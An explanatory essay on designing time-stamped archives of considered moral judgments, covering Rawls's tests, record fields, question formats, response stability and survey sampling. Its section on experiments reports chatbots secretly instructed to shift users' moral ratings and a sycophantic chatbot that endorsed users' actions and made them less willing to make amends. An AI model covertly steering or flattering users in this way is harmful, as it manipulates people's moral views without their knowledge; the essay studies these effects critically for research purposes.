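# Building time-stamped archives of considered human moral judgments

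## Why moral judgments are worth recording with dates

A dated archive of moral judgments preserves people's answers to moral questions in a form that lets others check when each person answered. Pollsters have asked moral questions for decades, and letters, sermons and court records hold much older answers. Most of this material is missing at least one detail needed for later comparison: the exact wording of the question, who answered it, when, how much thought they gave it, or who or what influenced them. Influence matters more now that many people discuss moral questions with chatbots, because experiments show that these conversations can change people's answers.

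Much of the vocabulary comes from the American political philosopher John Rawls, who proposed a method for testing moral principles in a 1951 paper and revised it in a 1971 book.

### From a judgment to reflective equilibrium

A moral judgment is a person's view of whether an act, policy or character is right, wrong, good or bad. Suppose a man agrees to sell his old laptop to his uncle for $200, then finds that he could get $300 online. His friend Ana says it would be wrong to go back on the deal. She has made a moral judgment, though it may have taken her only two seconds.

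A considered judgment is a moral judgment that a person makes with adequate information, attention and calm, and without a distorting personal stake. Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, sets aside judgments that people make hesitantly, while upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain from the answer. Ana's judgment qualifies if she knows what the two men agreed, has thought it over calmly and will get no share of the extra $100. The seller's view that his uncle won't mind is not a considered judgment, because the seller profits from it.

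Rawls (1951), in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, had been stricter. There a considered judgment has to pass seven tests:

1. The judge will not suffer for deciding one way or the other.
2. The judge does not stand to gain personally.
3. The case is a real conflict of interests, preferably an ordinary one.
4. The judge has looked carefully into the facts, and everyone concerned has had a fair chance to state their side.
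5. The judge feels certain.
6. The judgment is stable, meaning that competent judges at other times and places have decided similar cases the same way.
7. The judge did not reach the answer by consciously applying an ethical principle.

A "competent" judge here needs only normal intelligence, ordinary knowledge of the world, a willingness to reconsider and the ability to imagine other people's interests. Rawls deliberately left a judge's opinions out of the definition, because choosing judges for their opinions would make the method circular.

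Taken literally, the third test would exclude most of what psychologists and pollsters collect, since they usually ask about invented cases. The book's shorter account omits this test. The sixth test is more useful to an archivist. Nobody can apply it to a single answer on the day it is given, because it requires judgments of similar cases made at other, known times. An archive that admitted only judgments already known to be stable would be useless for detecting change, so it makes sense to record judgments first and test their stability later.

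Reflective equilibrium is the state a person reaches by adjusting principles and considered judgments to each other until they fit. Suppose Ana also believes that people must always keep their promises. She then remembers thinking it was fine for a colleague to break a lunch appointment to take a child to hospital. This conflicts with her principle, so she amends it to say that a promise binds unless keeping it would harm someone far more than breaking it would. A hundred dollars does not meet that standard, so her judgment about the laptop stands. With another principle, she might have given up the judgment instead.

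For Rawls, even firm convictions, such as the injustice of religious intolerance, are only "provisional fixed points", and a new case or argument can upset an equilibrium that seemed settled. Rawls also distinguished two versions of the search for equilibrium. In the modest one, a person makes small corrections to existing judgments using principles that already nearly fit them. In the ambitious one, the person considers every plausible conception of justice and the arguments for each, which may change the judgments radically. Rawls thought moral philosophy should aim at the ambitious version, doubted that anyone could complete it, and left open whether a person's starting judgments affect where that person ends up. If they do, a record made only at the end omits starting judgments that influenced the result and that no one can reconstruct.

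In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls treats considered judgments in reflective equilibrium as a class of facts for checking principles, but on the same page he says that only the views of the reader and the author count for the book's purposes, which does not favour a large archive. His 1951 paper, "Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics", gives a better reason for asking many people. Rawls argued there that individual predilections tend to cancel out once the judgments come from many people and cover a wide variety of cases.

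### What a reference point is for

A reference point is a record of moral opinion that researchers can compare with later opinion. Suppose that 70 per cent of a sample in 2026 say it would be wrong to back out of the laptop sale, and that only half of a similar sample say so in 2036. The dates show which result came first, so a researcher can tell how far opinion moved, in which direction, and between which years. The simplest use of a reference point is to detect such a change, though the dates alone will not explain it.

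Dated judgments can also be used to check conclusions that people reach with the help of AI. A committee might draft principles of fair dealing with an AI system and find that they match its members' own judgments. If the members have taken advice from the same system for years, the match means little. Rawls had a version of this worry in 1951, and the seventh test is there because nobody can honestly test a principle against judgments it has already produced. Judgments from people the system never advised would give the committee an outside check. A mismatch would give the members a reason to re-examine their conclusions, though it would not prove them wrong, since an old judgment has no automatic authority over a new one.

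The record can also supply material for ethical inquiry. A philosopher who works from personal convictions has only one person's judgments, while an archive offers many people's, including those that conflict. Some will turn out to be mistaken. In Rawls's example, people often blame others for traits those people could not have changed, then withdraw the blame once someone points out the principle it violates. An inquirer needs both the original judgment and the correction.

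### Experiments in which chatbots shift moral judgments

The best evidence that the shifts last comes from Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*. They built two chatbots on OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. One argued from deontology, which judges acts by moral rules, and the other from utilitarianism, which judges them by their effect on overall well-being. In the first study, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed the same dilemmas with one of the chatbots, assigned at random, and two weeks after that they judged them alone again.

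The researchers scored the answers using a method called process dissociation. In ten of the dilemmas, a harmful act brings the better overall result, so utilitarianism and deontology conflict. In the other ten, the harm brings too little benefit, so both views reject it. In the method's standard form, the utilitarian score is the share of harmful acts a person rejects where the views agree minus the share they reject where the views conflict. The deontological score is the share they reject where the views conflict divided by one minus the utilitarian score. For example, someone who rejects nine acts where the views agree and five where they conflict scores 0.4 for utilitarianism and about 0.83 for deontology.

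Right after the conversations, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations on the deontological score and 0.98 on the utilitarian score, with each group leaning the way its chatbot had argued. Two weeks later the gaps were 0.53 and 0.73. The deontological gap had shrunk by about two fifths, which is more than the slight decay Lyu and colleagues describe. Still, much of the effect remained, even though participants had no further contact with the chatbot.

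A second study, of 274 Americans, added a control group that answered alone. Compared with that group, people who talked to the deontological chatbot scored 0.77 standard deviations higher on deontology, and people who talked to the utilitarian one scored 0.67 higher on utilitarianism. Everyone then rated 11 proposed policies, including mandatory vaccination and legal euthanasia. The chatbots had discussed dilemmas without arguing for any policy. The rise in deontological leaning was still associated with less support for ten of the policies and less willingness to vote for all 11, while the rise in utilitarian leaning had no such effect. These estimates of an indirect effect are weaker evidence than the shifts themselves, but they suggest that asking contributors only whether they discussed a particular question with an AI would not give an archivist enough information.

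Much shorter conversations also affected moral judgments. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 young adults in Hong Kong rated eight mild wrongs, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). After rating each of four cases, participants discussed it for five minutes with a chatbot secretly instructed to lower ratings above 5 and raise ratings below 5. After each of the other four, they chatted about neutral topics, such as cats and dogs. Then they rated each case again. Among people whom the chatbot had pushed in both directions, low ratings rose from 3.19 to 4.44 on average and high ones fell from 7.49 to 7.10. The control ratings stayed at 5.40. When 47 of the 53 rated the cases again two weeks later, the averages had moved a little further,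 to 4.67 and 6.97.

Teng and colleagues say this effect strengthened with time, but the difference between the second and third ratings was well within chance. The chatbot also always pushed towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way on their own. Drift did not cause the immediate shift, since ratings of the control cases did not move over the five minutes. But high ratings of control cases did fall over the two weeks, so drift may account for part of what looks like lasting persuasion. Lyu and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning the direction of persuasion at random. Teng and colleagues also infer from participants' equal ratings of both chatbots as likeable and convincing that they did not notice the influence. This is weak evidence, and asking participants directly would have been better.

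*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) examines whether people weigh a chatbot's reasons or just accept its answer. Its three single-session British studies used everyday dilemmas, including the laptop sale. In the first, 189 people read selfish or altruistic advice, and their answers differed by about 13 points on a 100-point scale depending on which they had read. Labeling the advice as coming from ChatGPT or from a human philosopher made no detectable difference, although participants rated the philosopher as more reliable. In the second study, with 490 people, some participants used a chatbot that had been giving ridiculous advice, such as recommending interpretive dance and potted plants to a person with idle teammates. Its later moral advice changed their answers about as much as advice from a chatbot that had been helpful.

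In the third study, 663 people received a recommendation to take the selfish option, with sensible reasons, absurd reasons or no reasons. A recommendation without reasons moved answers about 7 points towards selfishness, and sensible reasons worked no better. Absurd reasons, such as that laptops become sentient and may feel underappreciated, moved answers about 7 points the other way. Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether advice seems good enough and then defer to it. Someone who does this can be calm, informed and disinterested, and so meet most of Rawls's conditions, while holding a judgment that came from the chatbot. They may also be unable to report its influence, since all three groups agreed to the same extent that they would have given their answer whatever the chatbot advised.

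The two studies with a follow-up were small, and both stopped at two weeks. The chatbots were older models, and in every case the researchers had told the model which side to take. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to ordinary use. It reports two experiments with 1,604 people in total. In one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Some used a version that endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models do, and others used one that flattered less. The first group judged themselves more in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and were less willing to make amends. The study measured only immediate effects and compared two altered chatbots with each other, so it doesn't show how far either moved people from what they would have thought alone.

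A chatbot can also have a bias that no one asked for. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that several leading models favoured inaction in moral dilemmas and answered "no" more often than "yes". However, *A moral Turing test* (2026), from Google DeepMind, found that people agreed less with moral judgments they believed came from an AI, whatever the true source. That suspicion protects people only when they recognise the source, and participants guessed it correctly less than three quarters of the time.

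Chatbots can change people's moral judgments, but nobody yet knows how much everyday use has changed them. Measuring this would require judgments recorded before people began using chatbots, with dates that others can trust. A judgment from before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 is very unlikely to reflect this influence, but an undated one might.

### What material exists

An archive could include four kinds of material. Surveys provide answers from large samples to fixed questions, seldom with reasons. Records of organised deliberation show what people thought after briefing and discussion. Older texts go back further than any survey, but mostly preserve the views of people who wrote and got into print. In new interviews, interviewers can ask exactly what a later reader will need to know, but these interviews start late, when some respondents already let a language model write their survey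 answers. Language models cannot fill the gaps. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models*, found that slight changes to the wording of 30 moral scenarios made model ratings match human ones less well. A brief search for an archive built for this purpose found none. The closest was The Human Record, a hobbyist's open online library of proverbs, parables and widely shared values, which does not record who judged what, or when.

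## Choosing what to record with each judgment

The smallest useful record of a moral judgment holds a question, a verdict (the bare answer, such as "wrong") and a date. In a few more minutes, an archivist can also record how sure the contributor is, the reasons for their verdict and what they think of the opposing view. Nobody can collect these details reliably years later, because by then the contributor may have forgotten them, changed their mind or died.

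### The fields of a record

An archivist should start by saving the exact question, in the language the contributor read, along with the answer options, any background information and the questions that came before it. People sometimes judge the same act differently when only the wording or order changes, which psychologists call a framing effect. In *Moral framing effects within subjects*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021) argue that giving different wordings to different people can't by itself show how large these effects are, so they tested four types of framing on the same people. Their results strengthened the case that some moral judgments are unreliable. If an archive records only "promise-breaking: 70 per cent against", a researcher who later gets 50 per cent with a new question can't tell whether the difference comes from a change in opinion or in wording.

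The wording also shows whether a question was a moral one. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) uses old survey answers to study a historical language model, which is one trained only on text written before a chosen date. It separates moral judgments from factual beliefs (whether smoking causes lung cancer), reports of behaviour (whether someone went to church last week), and predictions (whether lotteries would encourage gambling). Two raters judged each item from its verbatim text, because the topic alone can mislead.

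Even answers to two moral questions about the same act can change differently over time. In the Hong Kong experiment, Teng and colleagues also asked how severely each wrongdoer should be punished. The chatbot conversations shifted these ratings slightly at first. Two weeks later that overall shift was gone, but the shift in ratings of how immoral the acts were remained. An archive that filed both questions under "disapproval" would lose this difference.

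An archive should record each verdict on the scale the contributor used. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked 288 people, mostly British, to rate six life-and-death dilemmas on a seven-point scale twice, about a week apart. On a typical dilemma, 49 per cent of people changed their rating but only 14 per cent crossed the midpoint. Yes-or-no answers would not have shown most of these changes. An option such as "can't decide" is also worth including, because people without a view will otherwise appear to have one.

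Confidence needs a separate question from severity, because a person can be certain that an act is only slightly wrong. Without a confidence rating, a later reader can't tell a settled view from one that the person was barely sure of and could easily reverse if asked again.

Contributors should give their reasons in their own words, after the verdict, so that being asked for reasons doesn't influence the verdict. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025) complains that standard models of preference are "designed to capture the what of a choice, not the why". In its example, someone who puts career before relationships looks the same in these models whether the cause is ambition or social pressure. A checklist of reasons is easier to analyse, but it limits later researchers to the categories that seemed important when it was written.

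The next item to record is what the contributor sees as the strongest objection to their judgment. Suppose that by 2036 many people think small informal deals don't bind anyone, and so no longer mind the nephew backing out of the laptop sale. Readers could use the objections recorded in 2026 to see whether people already knew this argument and rejected it or had never thought of it, whereas they could only guess from the reasons alone.

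To record reflective endorsement, the archivist later shows contributors their own verdict, reasons and objection and asks whether they still accept the judgment. Without this review, users of the archive can't tell a first reaction from a view the person stands by. The archivist should store the reviewed answer alongside the original and never overwrite it.

Asking contributors what would change their minds helps separate their moral beliefs from their factual ones. Someone may call the nephew's act wrong only because they assume the uncle can't easily replace the laptop. If laptops later cost $20, that person might give a different verdict even though their moral views hadn't changed. A reader who didn't know about the assumption would mistake this for moral change.

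The last field covers the conditions of answering: the date and place, whether the contributor answered on paper, by phone or in person, who else was there, any payment, the time taken and any personal stake. It should also record when the contributor had recent conversations with AI systems on any moral topic and what they were about, rather than whether the contributor felt influenced. Users of the archive need this field to check whether an answer was a considered judgment and to exclude answers that came after a chatbot's advice.

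The record below is invented. It also has a row for repeat answers, which the stability experiments described further on show to be necessary.

| Field | Entry (invented) |
|---|---|
| Question and language | English. "A man has agreed to sell his old laptop to his uncle for $200. Before handing it over, he learns that a stranger would pay $300. Would it be wrong to sell it to the stranger instead?" Options: wrong, not wrong, can't decide. No background information. Fourth of ten questions. |
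| Verdict | Wrong (2 November 2026) |
| Confidence | 7 out of 10 |
| Reasons | "He gave his word, and his uncle has probably stopped looking. I'd mind less if the buyer was a shop, I'm not sure why." |
| Strongest objection | "It's a hundred dollars. The uncle might well tell him to take it." |
| Repeat answers | Not wrong (9 November), wrong (16 November) |
| Reflective endorsement | Reviewed on 16 November, after the third answer. Still accepts "wrong", confidence now 6. "He could just ring his uncle and ask. I hadn't thought of that." |
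| What would change their mind | "If he needed the money for rent, or if the uncle had only said maybe." |
| Conditions | At home, alone, on paper, 6 minutes, paid $5. Not buying or selling anything. Last asked a chatbot for personal advice in October, about a dispute with a landlord. |

If the archivist had collected only the 9 November answer, the archive would have recorded this person as taking the opposite side.

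### People who agree on the verdict but not on the reasons

Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) show in *Agreement Is Not Alignment* how much a verdict can leave out. They selected 500 short moral questions from ETHICS, a widely used test set. Seven language models and three people from a pool of five judged each question. The three strongest models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2, matched the majority human verdict 88 to 89 per cent of the time.

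On three of the five types of question, people and models also chose the grounds for their judgments from fixed lists. Their choices differed most clearly on excuses. In one item, someone who is supposed to pay cash at a toll booth refuses, giving the excuse that they stole the car. All the people and models rejected this excuse, but two of the three people called it irrelevant to the duty to pay, while all the models called it morally wrong. Across the excuse questions, people most often chose "irrelevant" (38 per cent), while the models most often chose "morally wrong" (56 to 57 per cent).

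Machidon and colleagues let people and models choose several moral principles, such as harm, honesty or promise-keeping, and measured the overlap between two lists by dividing the number of principles on both by the number on either. If one list has harm and honesty and the other has harm and respect, the overlap is one third. For everyday wrongs, the average overlap was 0.35 between a person and a model and 0.42 between two people. For excuses, the figures were 0.24 and 0.27. Most of the mismatch therefore reflects ordinary variety in the reasons people give, and the models' consistent tilt towards "morally wrong" is better evidence that they differ from people.

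The human figures matter more for an archive. The annotators agreed with one another on about 88 per cent of verdicts, so an archive that recorded only verdicts would show near-consensus and hide how often people reached the same verdict for different reasons. Those reasons could lead to different verdicts in a new case. Someone who objects to the laptop sale because it breaks a promise will probably still object if the uncle has forgotten the deal, while someone who objects because it hurts the uncle may not. The five annotators had similar Central European backgrounds, so their answers can't show how common such differences are elsewhere. They also chose their reasons from a list, which is a crude way to give them.

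### Four ways to ask

An abstract item asks for agreement with a general statement, such as "people should keep their promises". These items are quick to answer, don't date easily and appear in many old surveys. But respondents imagine different cases, so two people who tick "agree" may hold very different views.

Short cases, like the laptop sale, give everyone the same facts. But they can be so strange that people don't take them seriously, and Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong note that critics have objected to dilemma experiments on these grounds. They can also go out of date, so a reader in 2076 may need a note on what $200 could buy and whether that was a normal price for an old laptop.

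It is unclear whether people answer cases or general statements more consistently over time. *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (Rehren, 2020), an earlier version of the dilemma study, compared the two using other researchers' data on 127 people. Depending on the moral theme, 13 to 20 per cent of people switched sides on a general statement over two and a half years, and 10 to 15 per cent over one year. On the dilemmas, 14 per cent switched within about a week and 12 per cent in the week after that. Rehren concludes that the two are about equally stable, but the intervals differ far too much to support that conclusion. Either people answer general statements more consistently, or most switching is noise that shows up within days. To find out, researchers would have to ask both kinds of question again after the same interval.

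In a paired choice, a person says which of two options is better, for example which of two patients should get a kidney. From many such choices, researchers can estimate how much weight the person gives to age, dependants or past crimes without asking them for a moral theory. But a forced choice hides indifference. Someone who thinks neither patient has a stronger claim may pick one today and the other tomorrow, and look inconsistent though their view hasn't changed.

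Open interviews produce the fullest reasons and can reveal considerations that no questionnaire writer expected, but they are slow, and the interviewer affects what people say. Their scores can also be hard to reproduce. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong cite a correlation of only 0.44 between people's first and second scores on the Moral Judgment Interview, which measures level of moral reasoning, compared with 0.72 for a short form of another moral reasoning test.

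Short cases make the best core for an archive because later researchers can present them unchanged to new people. A few abstract items would link the archive to older surveys, and interviews with some contributors would show what they meant by their short answers. Paired choices suit questions about priorities, provided people can also answer "no difference".

### Moral Graph Elicitation

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, developed a kind of interview that records people's values and which of those values they consider wiser. They designed it to guide the training of language models. By a value they mean something a person looks for when choosing that matters in itself, beyond being useful for the choice. When someone picks a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend, whether it is open is a practical matter, but whether it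 allows an intimate conversation reflects a value. The process, called Moral Graph Elicitation, works like this:

1. The participant picks one of three questions that a user might ask a chatbot. In one, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what she should do. The others concern a 10-year-old who won't do his homework and the weapons used by the rioters of 6 January.
2. A chatbot built on the language model GPT-4 asks what an AI system should consider when it replies. If the participant answers with a slogan, the chatbot asks what good the slogan protects, or asks for a personal story or a role model.
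3. The chatbot turns the answers into a "values card" with a title, a summary and a list of things to pay attention to. The participant edits the card until it seems right, and the researchers merge duplicates.
4. GPT-4 writes stories in which a fictional person moves from one card's value to another's. Each participant reads three and says whether the person became wiser.
5. If most participants say yes, the researchers draw an arrow from the old value to the new one, for that kind of situation only. Together the arrows form the moral graph.
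6. An algorithm called PageRank, originally a way to rank web pages, ranks the values. Arrows from highly ranked values count for more.

In a trial with 500 Americans, chosen to match the country by age, sex and political affiliation, the median participant took 15 minutes and 97 per cent finished with a values card. The trial produced a graph of 85 values and 100 arrows. Some 89 per cent of participants thought their own value was placed fairly. In 60 conversations, participants mentioned having had or considered an abortion, and their most common card was "Informed Autonomy". This card rose towards the top of the ranking as more votes came in, though nobody had named these participants as experts.

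The arrows would be useful in an archive because they show which changes of value people would count as learning. A later reader could check whether opinion moved in those directions.

The weakness is the method's reliance on GPT-4, which asks the questions, words the cards and writes the stories. Because GPT-4 is told to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, a "yes" may partly reflect good storytelling. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge this and say they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people. High satisfaction doesn't rule out this influence, since people may happily adopt a well-phrased value that wasn't quite theirs. The trial also covered only one country and three questions, and it asked what an AI system should consider, which may differ from what a person would consider when advising a friend. The graph leaves out conflicts that participants couldn't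 resolve, about 4 per cent of the time, though an archive should keep them. A year later Edelman and colleagues, including all three researchers behind the trial, described such structured models of value as still mostly theoretical.

An archivist could keep the cards and the question about wisdom but use human interviewers and save the full transcripts. It would also help to write each story in both directions and show each version to half the participants. If most people called the change a gain in wisdom in both versions, the votes would reflect the stories more than the values.

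### How steady one person's answers are

An archive that compares someone's answer in 2026 with the same person's answer in 2036 needs to know how often the two would differ if the person's view had not changed. The usual measure is response stability:

*response stability = times the person gave their most common answer ÷ times they answered the question*

Someone who picks the same patient eight times out of ten is 80 per cent stable. With two options, the score runs from 50 to 100 per cent, and instability is 100 per cent minus the score. Scores based on few answers overstate stability because the most common answer is identified only after all the answers are given. Someone who tossed a coin each time would average 75 per cent over three answers and about 62 per cent over ten.

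Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. Participants judged 60 pairs per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Every session repeated the same six pairs, with the patients and their features in a different order. The samples were small, with 19 people in the first study and 52 in the second answering enough questions to be included.

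On pairs where nearly everyone agreed, people gave the same answer about 99 per cent of the time. On controversial pairs, 10 to 15 per cent of answers differed from the person's usual one, though the abstract gives a range of 10 to 18 per cent. Only 5 of the 52 people in the second study answered every repeated pair consistently. Slips of the finger were probably not the main cause, because people in that study were asked to confirm every choice and went back less than 2 per cent of the time.

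In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues repeated the experiment on a larger scale and analysed data from 404 people who had completed three to five sessions. Average instability ranged from 6 to 20 per cent, depending on the pair.

In both papers, the best-supported predictor of instability was how close the decision was for that person. The researchers used each person's other answers to estimate how much weight that person gave each feature, then added up the weights for each patient. The smaller the gap between the two totals, the more the person wavered. Keswani and colleagues also found more wavering among people who seemed to weigh many features at once and, to a lesser extent, among those who took longer. Boerstler and colleagues found that people took longer over their unusual answers, for instance 13.7 seconds against 9.1 on one pair, so carelessness is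 an unlikely explanation.

### How many times to ask

Suppose that each time people answer a two-option question, they have a 0.15 probability of giving an answer other than their usual one, independently of their other answers. If each person answers once in 2026 and once in 2036, the two answers will differ when exactly one of them is not the usual one, which has a probability of 2 × 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.255. So 25.5 per cent of people would seem to have changed their minds even if nobody had.

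For the same reason, the 14 per cent switching rate in the dilemma study does not mean that its participants were about as unstable as the kidney participants. A person switches when one of their two answers departs from their usual one and the other does not, so a 14 per cent switching rate corresponds to each answer departing only about 8 per cent of the time.

Asking several times in each period and taking the majority answer reduces the problem:

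| Answers per person in each period | Chance that the majority differs from the usual answer | Chance that two periods differ with no change of view |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.0% | 25.5% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 11.4% |
| 5 | 2.7% | 5.2% |
| 7 | 1.2% | 2.4% |

These figures are somewhat optimistic because they assume that everyone wavers equally. Suppose instead that half the people never waver and the other half depart from their usual answer 30 per cent of the time. The average rate is still 15 per cent, and single answers would differ in 21 per cent of cases. Three answers per period would reduce this only to 17 per cent, and five to 14 per cent, because extra answers help least with the people who waver most.

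Contributors also drop out with each extra session. Of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks in the study by Keswani and colleagues, 404 completed at least three sessions and 132 completed five. An archive that required seven would record the judgments of unusually patient people.

For questions likely to divide people, a sensible standard is to collect three answers from each contributor, on separate days over about two weeks. Five are worthwhile for a smaller group whose individual changes the archivist wants to follow. One is enough when almost everyone agrees, and perhaps when the archivist needs only group percentages, where individual noise partly cancels out. The archivist should keep every answer as well as the majority, because a contributor whose answers split two to one in both periods may have no settled view to compare.

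### Whether reflection steadies judgments

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found little sign that the changes in their study came from reflection, so asking people to review their judgments may not stop them from wavering. A change made for good reasons should usually last, but among the 241 people who returned for a third round, those who had switched sides on a dilemma between the first two rounds had about five times the odds of switching again by the third. People who scored higher on a test of open-minded thinking changed no more often than others. About 16 per cent said that thinking or talking about the cases had changed their mind on at least one of them, but these people accounted for only about a fifth of the switches, and some of them had not changed any rating.

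This is good evidence that most week-to-week changes don't come from reflection, but we can learn little from it about what reflection does when it happens, because nobody in the study had to reflect. The kidney experiments don't answer this question either. Slower answers were less stable, but a few seconds of hesitation is not a review of one's reasons, and hard cases both take longer and divide people.

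Some participants in the study by Keswani and colleagues relied on fewer features of the patients as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have been tired and looking for a shortcut. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers need people's reasons as well as their choices to distinguish these explanations.

An archive could test whether reflection steadies people's judgments or only changes them. After everyone's first set of answers, half the contributors, chosen at random, would review their reasons and objections. Some weeks later, everyone would answer again on several days. The cases would need new names and details, because contributors who had reviewed an answer might otherwise repeat it from memory and look steadier than they are. In the dilemma study, researchers renamed the characters to make the cases harder to recognise. If reflection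 steadies judgments, the contributors who reviewed theirs will contradict themselves less often from day to day than the others. If it only changes judgments, their answers will shift but vary as much as everyone else's.

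## Choosing whose judgments to record

A full record takes each contributor several sittings, so no archive can collect one from everybody. The archivist has to choose a population to describe and then find a way to reach it. Mistakes at this stage are permanent, because nobody in 2036 can ask an overlooked group what its members thought in 2026.

### Four possible populations

The adults of one country are the easiest population to describe. Government statistics show how many of them are old, poor or university-educated, so the archivist can check a sample against those figures, and a later researcher can draw a new sample in the same way. National samples also suit questions that a country settles by law, such as euthanasia. But moral traditions and the effects of many decisions cross borders.

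A sample of all living adults suits questions that no country can settle alone, such as what people owe to future generations. Nobody has a list of the world's adults, so in practice a global sample combines national samples, some much better than others. The archivist needs a rule for combining them. If each country supplies 1,000 people and the archivist takes a plain average, one adult in Iceland has as much influence as roughly 3,000 in India. If countries contribute in proportion to population, a global sample of 10,000 may well include nobody from Iceland.

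Affected groups are the people who would live with the consequences of a judgment, such as dialysis patients when the question is who should get a kidney. They know things that others have to imagine, so an archive that excluded them would lose some of its best-informed contributors. They are also likely to have a personal stake, which Rawls treated as a reason to set a judgment aside. Still, it makes more sense to include them, record the stake and let later readers decide whether it distorted the judgment.

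Moral specialists are people whose work involves moral questions, such as philosophers, clergy, religious jurists and members of hospital ethics committees. They have usually heard the main objections to their views and can explain why they reject those objections. But many have had similar training, and some were appointed by institutions with views of their own. An archivist should pick specialists by role and never by opinion, for the same reason that Rawls left opinions out of his definition of a competent judge. Specialists outside the West get less attention. In the discussion under *Culturally Variant Intuitions*, a comparative philosophy blog post, its author observes that experimental philosophers mostly survey laypeople in other cultures and seldom study those cultures' own philosophers. Anyone who compares Western professors with the Chinese public could easily mistake an effect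 of training for an effect of culture.

For most archives, a national sample is the best core because it makes it simple to compare percentages from year to year. Judgments from affected groups and specialists belong in separate, labelled collections, because if 200 clergy are mixed unlabelled among 1,500 members of the public, the average describes neither group.

### Random samples and volunteers

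In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known, non-zero chance of selection. American pollsters often start from the postal service's list of addresses, pick households at random and write to them. Because chance alone decides whom they invite, they can calculate how far chance is likely to mislead them. For a question with two answers, the usual margin of error is:

*margin of error = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)*

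Here p is the share of people who give one of the answers, and n is the sample size. With 1,500 people and an even split, the margin is 2.5 percentage points. So if half the country thinks the laptop sale is wrong, about 95 of 100 such samples will give a figure between 47.5 and 52.5 per cent.

Volunteers in an opt-in sample have typically clicked on an advertisement or joined a website that pays for completed surveys, and nobody knows each person's chance of being included. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* describes a 2021 test by the American polling organisation, with nearly 30,000 people, that compared three opt-in and three random samples with 28 official figures on matters such as voting, health and work. The random samples were wrong by 2.6 percentage points on average and the opt-in samples by 5.8. On the questions that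 allowed a breakdown by group, the opt-in error was about 11 points for people under 30 and for Hispanic adults, against 3.6 in the random samples.

Polls of moral opinion can't be checked against an official figure, because none exists. The nearest available test is a comparison of two polls in Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results*. In an opt-in poll in December 2023, 48 per cent of Americans under 30 said that abortion should be illegal always or in all but special circumstances. The next month, Pew asked a random sample the same question in the same words, and 23 per cent of that age group gave those answers. An archive that kept only the opt-in poll would have recorded about twice as much opposition among young adults as the random sample did.

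Much of the error comes from bogus respondents, who click through surveys for the reward. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, analysed answers from 11,114 volunteers and found that 18 per cent failed at least one of four trap questions. One in ten claimed to have visited the International Space Station. Removing these people improved the data, but keeping only volunteers whose names and addresses matched a list of voters made one important measure worse. The share who had answered "yes" to at least ten of 15 unrelated questions rose from 7 per cent before any screening to 12 per cent after the matching. Many sincere people had refused to give their details, and many bogus respondents had given details that matched. An archivist who requires real names as proof of good faith may therefore lose the better contributors.

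Bogus respondents distort results most for small groups, because many claim whatever identity might qualify them for a survey. Suppose that 1,800 of 10,000 volunteers are bogus and that 3 per cent of these claim to belong to a community that makes up 0.5 per cent of the country. The sample would then include 54 false members of that community and only 41 real ones.

Collecting more answers does not solve the problem. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, in *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, examined a survey of Facebook users that collected about 250,000 answers a week in 2021. By May it overestimated the share of vaccinated adults by 17 points, while a well-made panel of about 1,000 people was off by about 4. Their explanation uses an exact formula:

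*error = ρ × √((N − n) ÷ n) × σ*

N is the size of the population, n is the number of people who answer, and σ is the spread of opinion, which is 0.5 when a yes-or-no question splits evenly. The important term is ρ, the correlation between whether people answer the survey and what their answer is. In a random sample with full response, ρ is close to zero. Suppose ρ is only 0.01 in a country of 255 million adults, 250,000 of whom answer. The square root is about 32, so the error is 0.01 × 32 × 0.5, or 16 percentage points, which is about the typical error of a random sample of ten people.

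### Non-response and weighting

Random selection determines who is invited but not who accepts. Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* (2026) reports that 92 per cent of the panel members invited to a survey in August answered it. The response rate was 3 per cent when the calculation also counted everyone who had declined to join the panel or had since left it.

A low response rate does harm only if the people who answer differ from those who don't, and they clearly differ in political and civic engagement. All three random panels in the 2021 test overestimated turnout at the previous year's election by 8 or 9 points, which Pew Research Center takes as a sign that such panels include too many engaged people. These people may also have unusual views about duty or obeying the law.

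The standard remedy is weighting, which means counting some answers more than others until the sample matches the population. If people under 30 make up 20 per cent of adults but only 10 per cent of respondents, each young respondent counts twice and each older one counts about 0.89 times. This costs some precision, which statisticians express as an effective sample size:

*effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² ÷ sum of the squared weights*

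With 1,500 respondents, the example gives an effective sample of 1,350.

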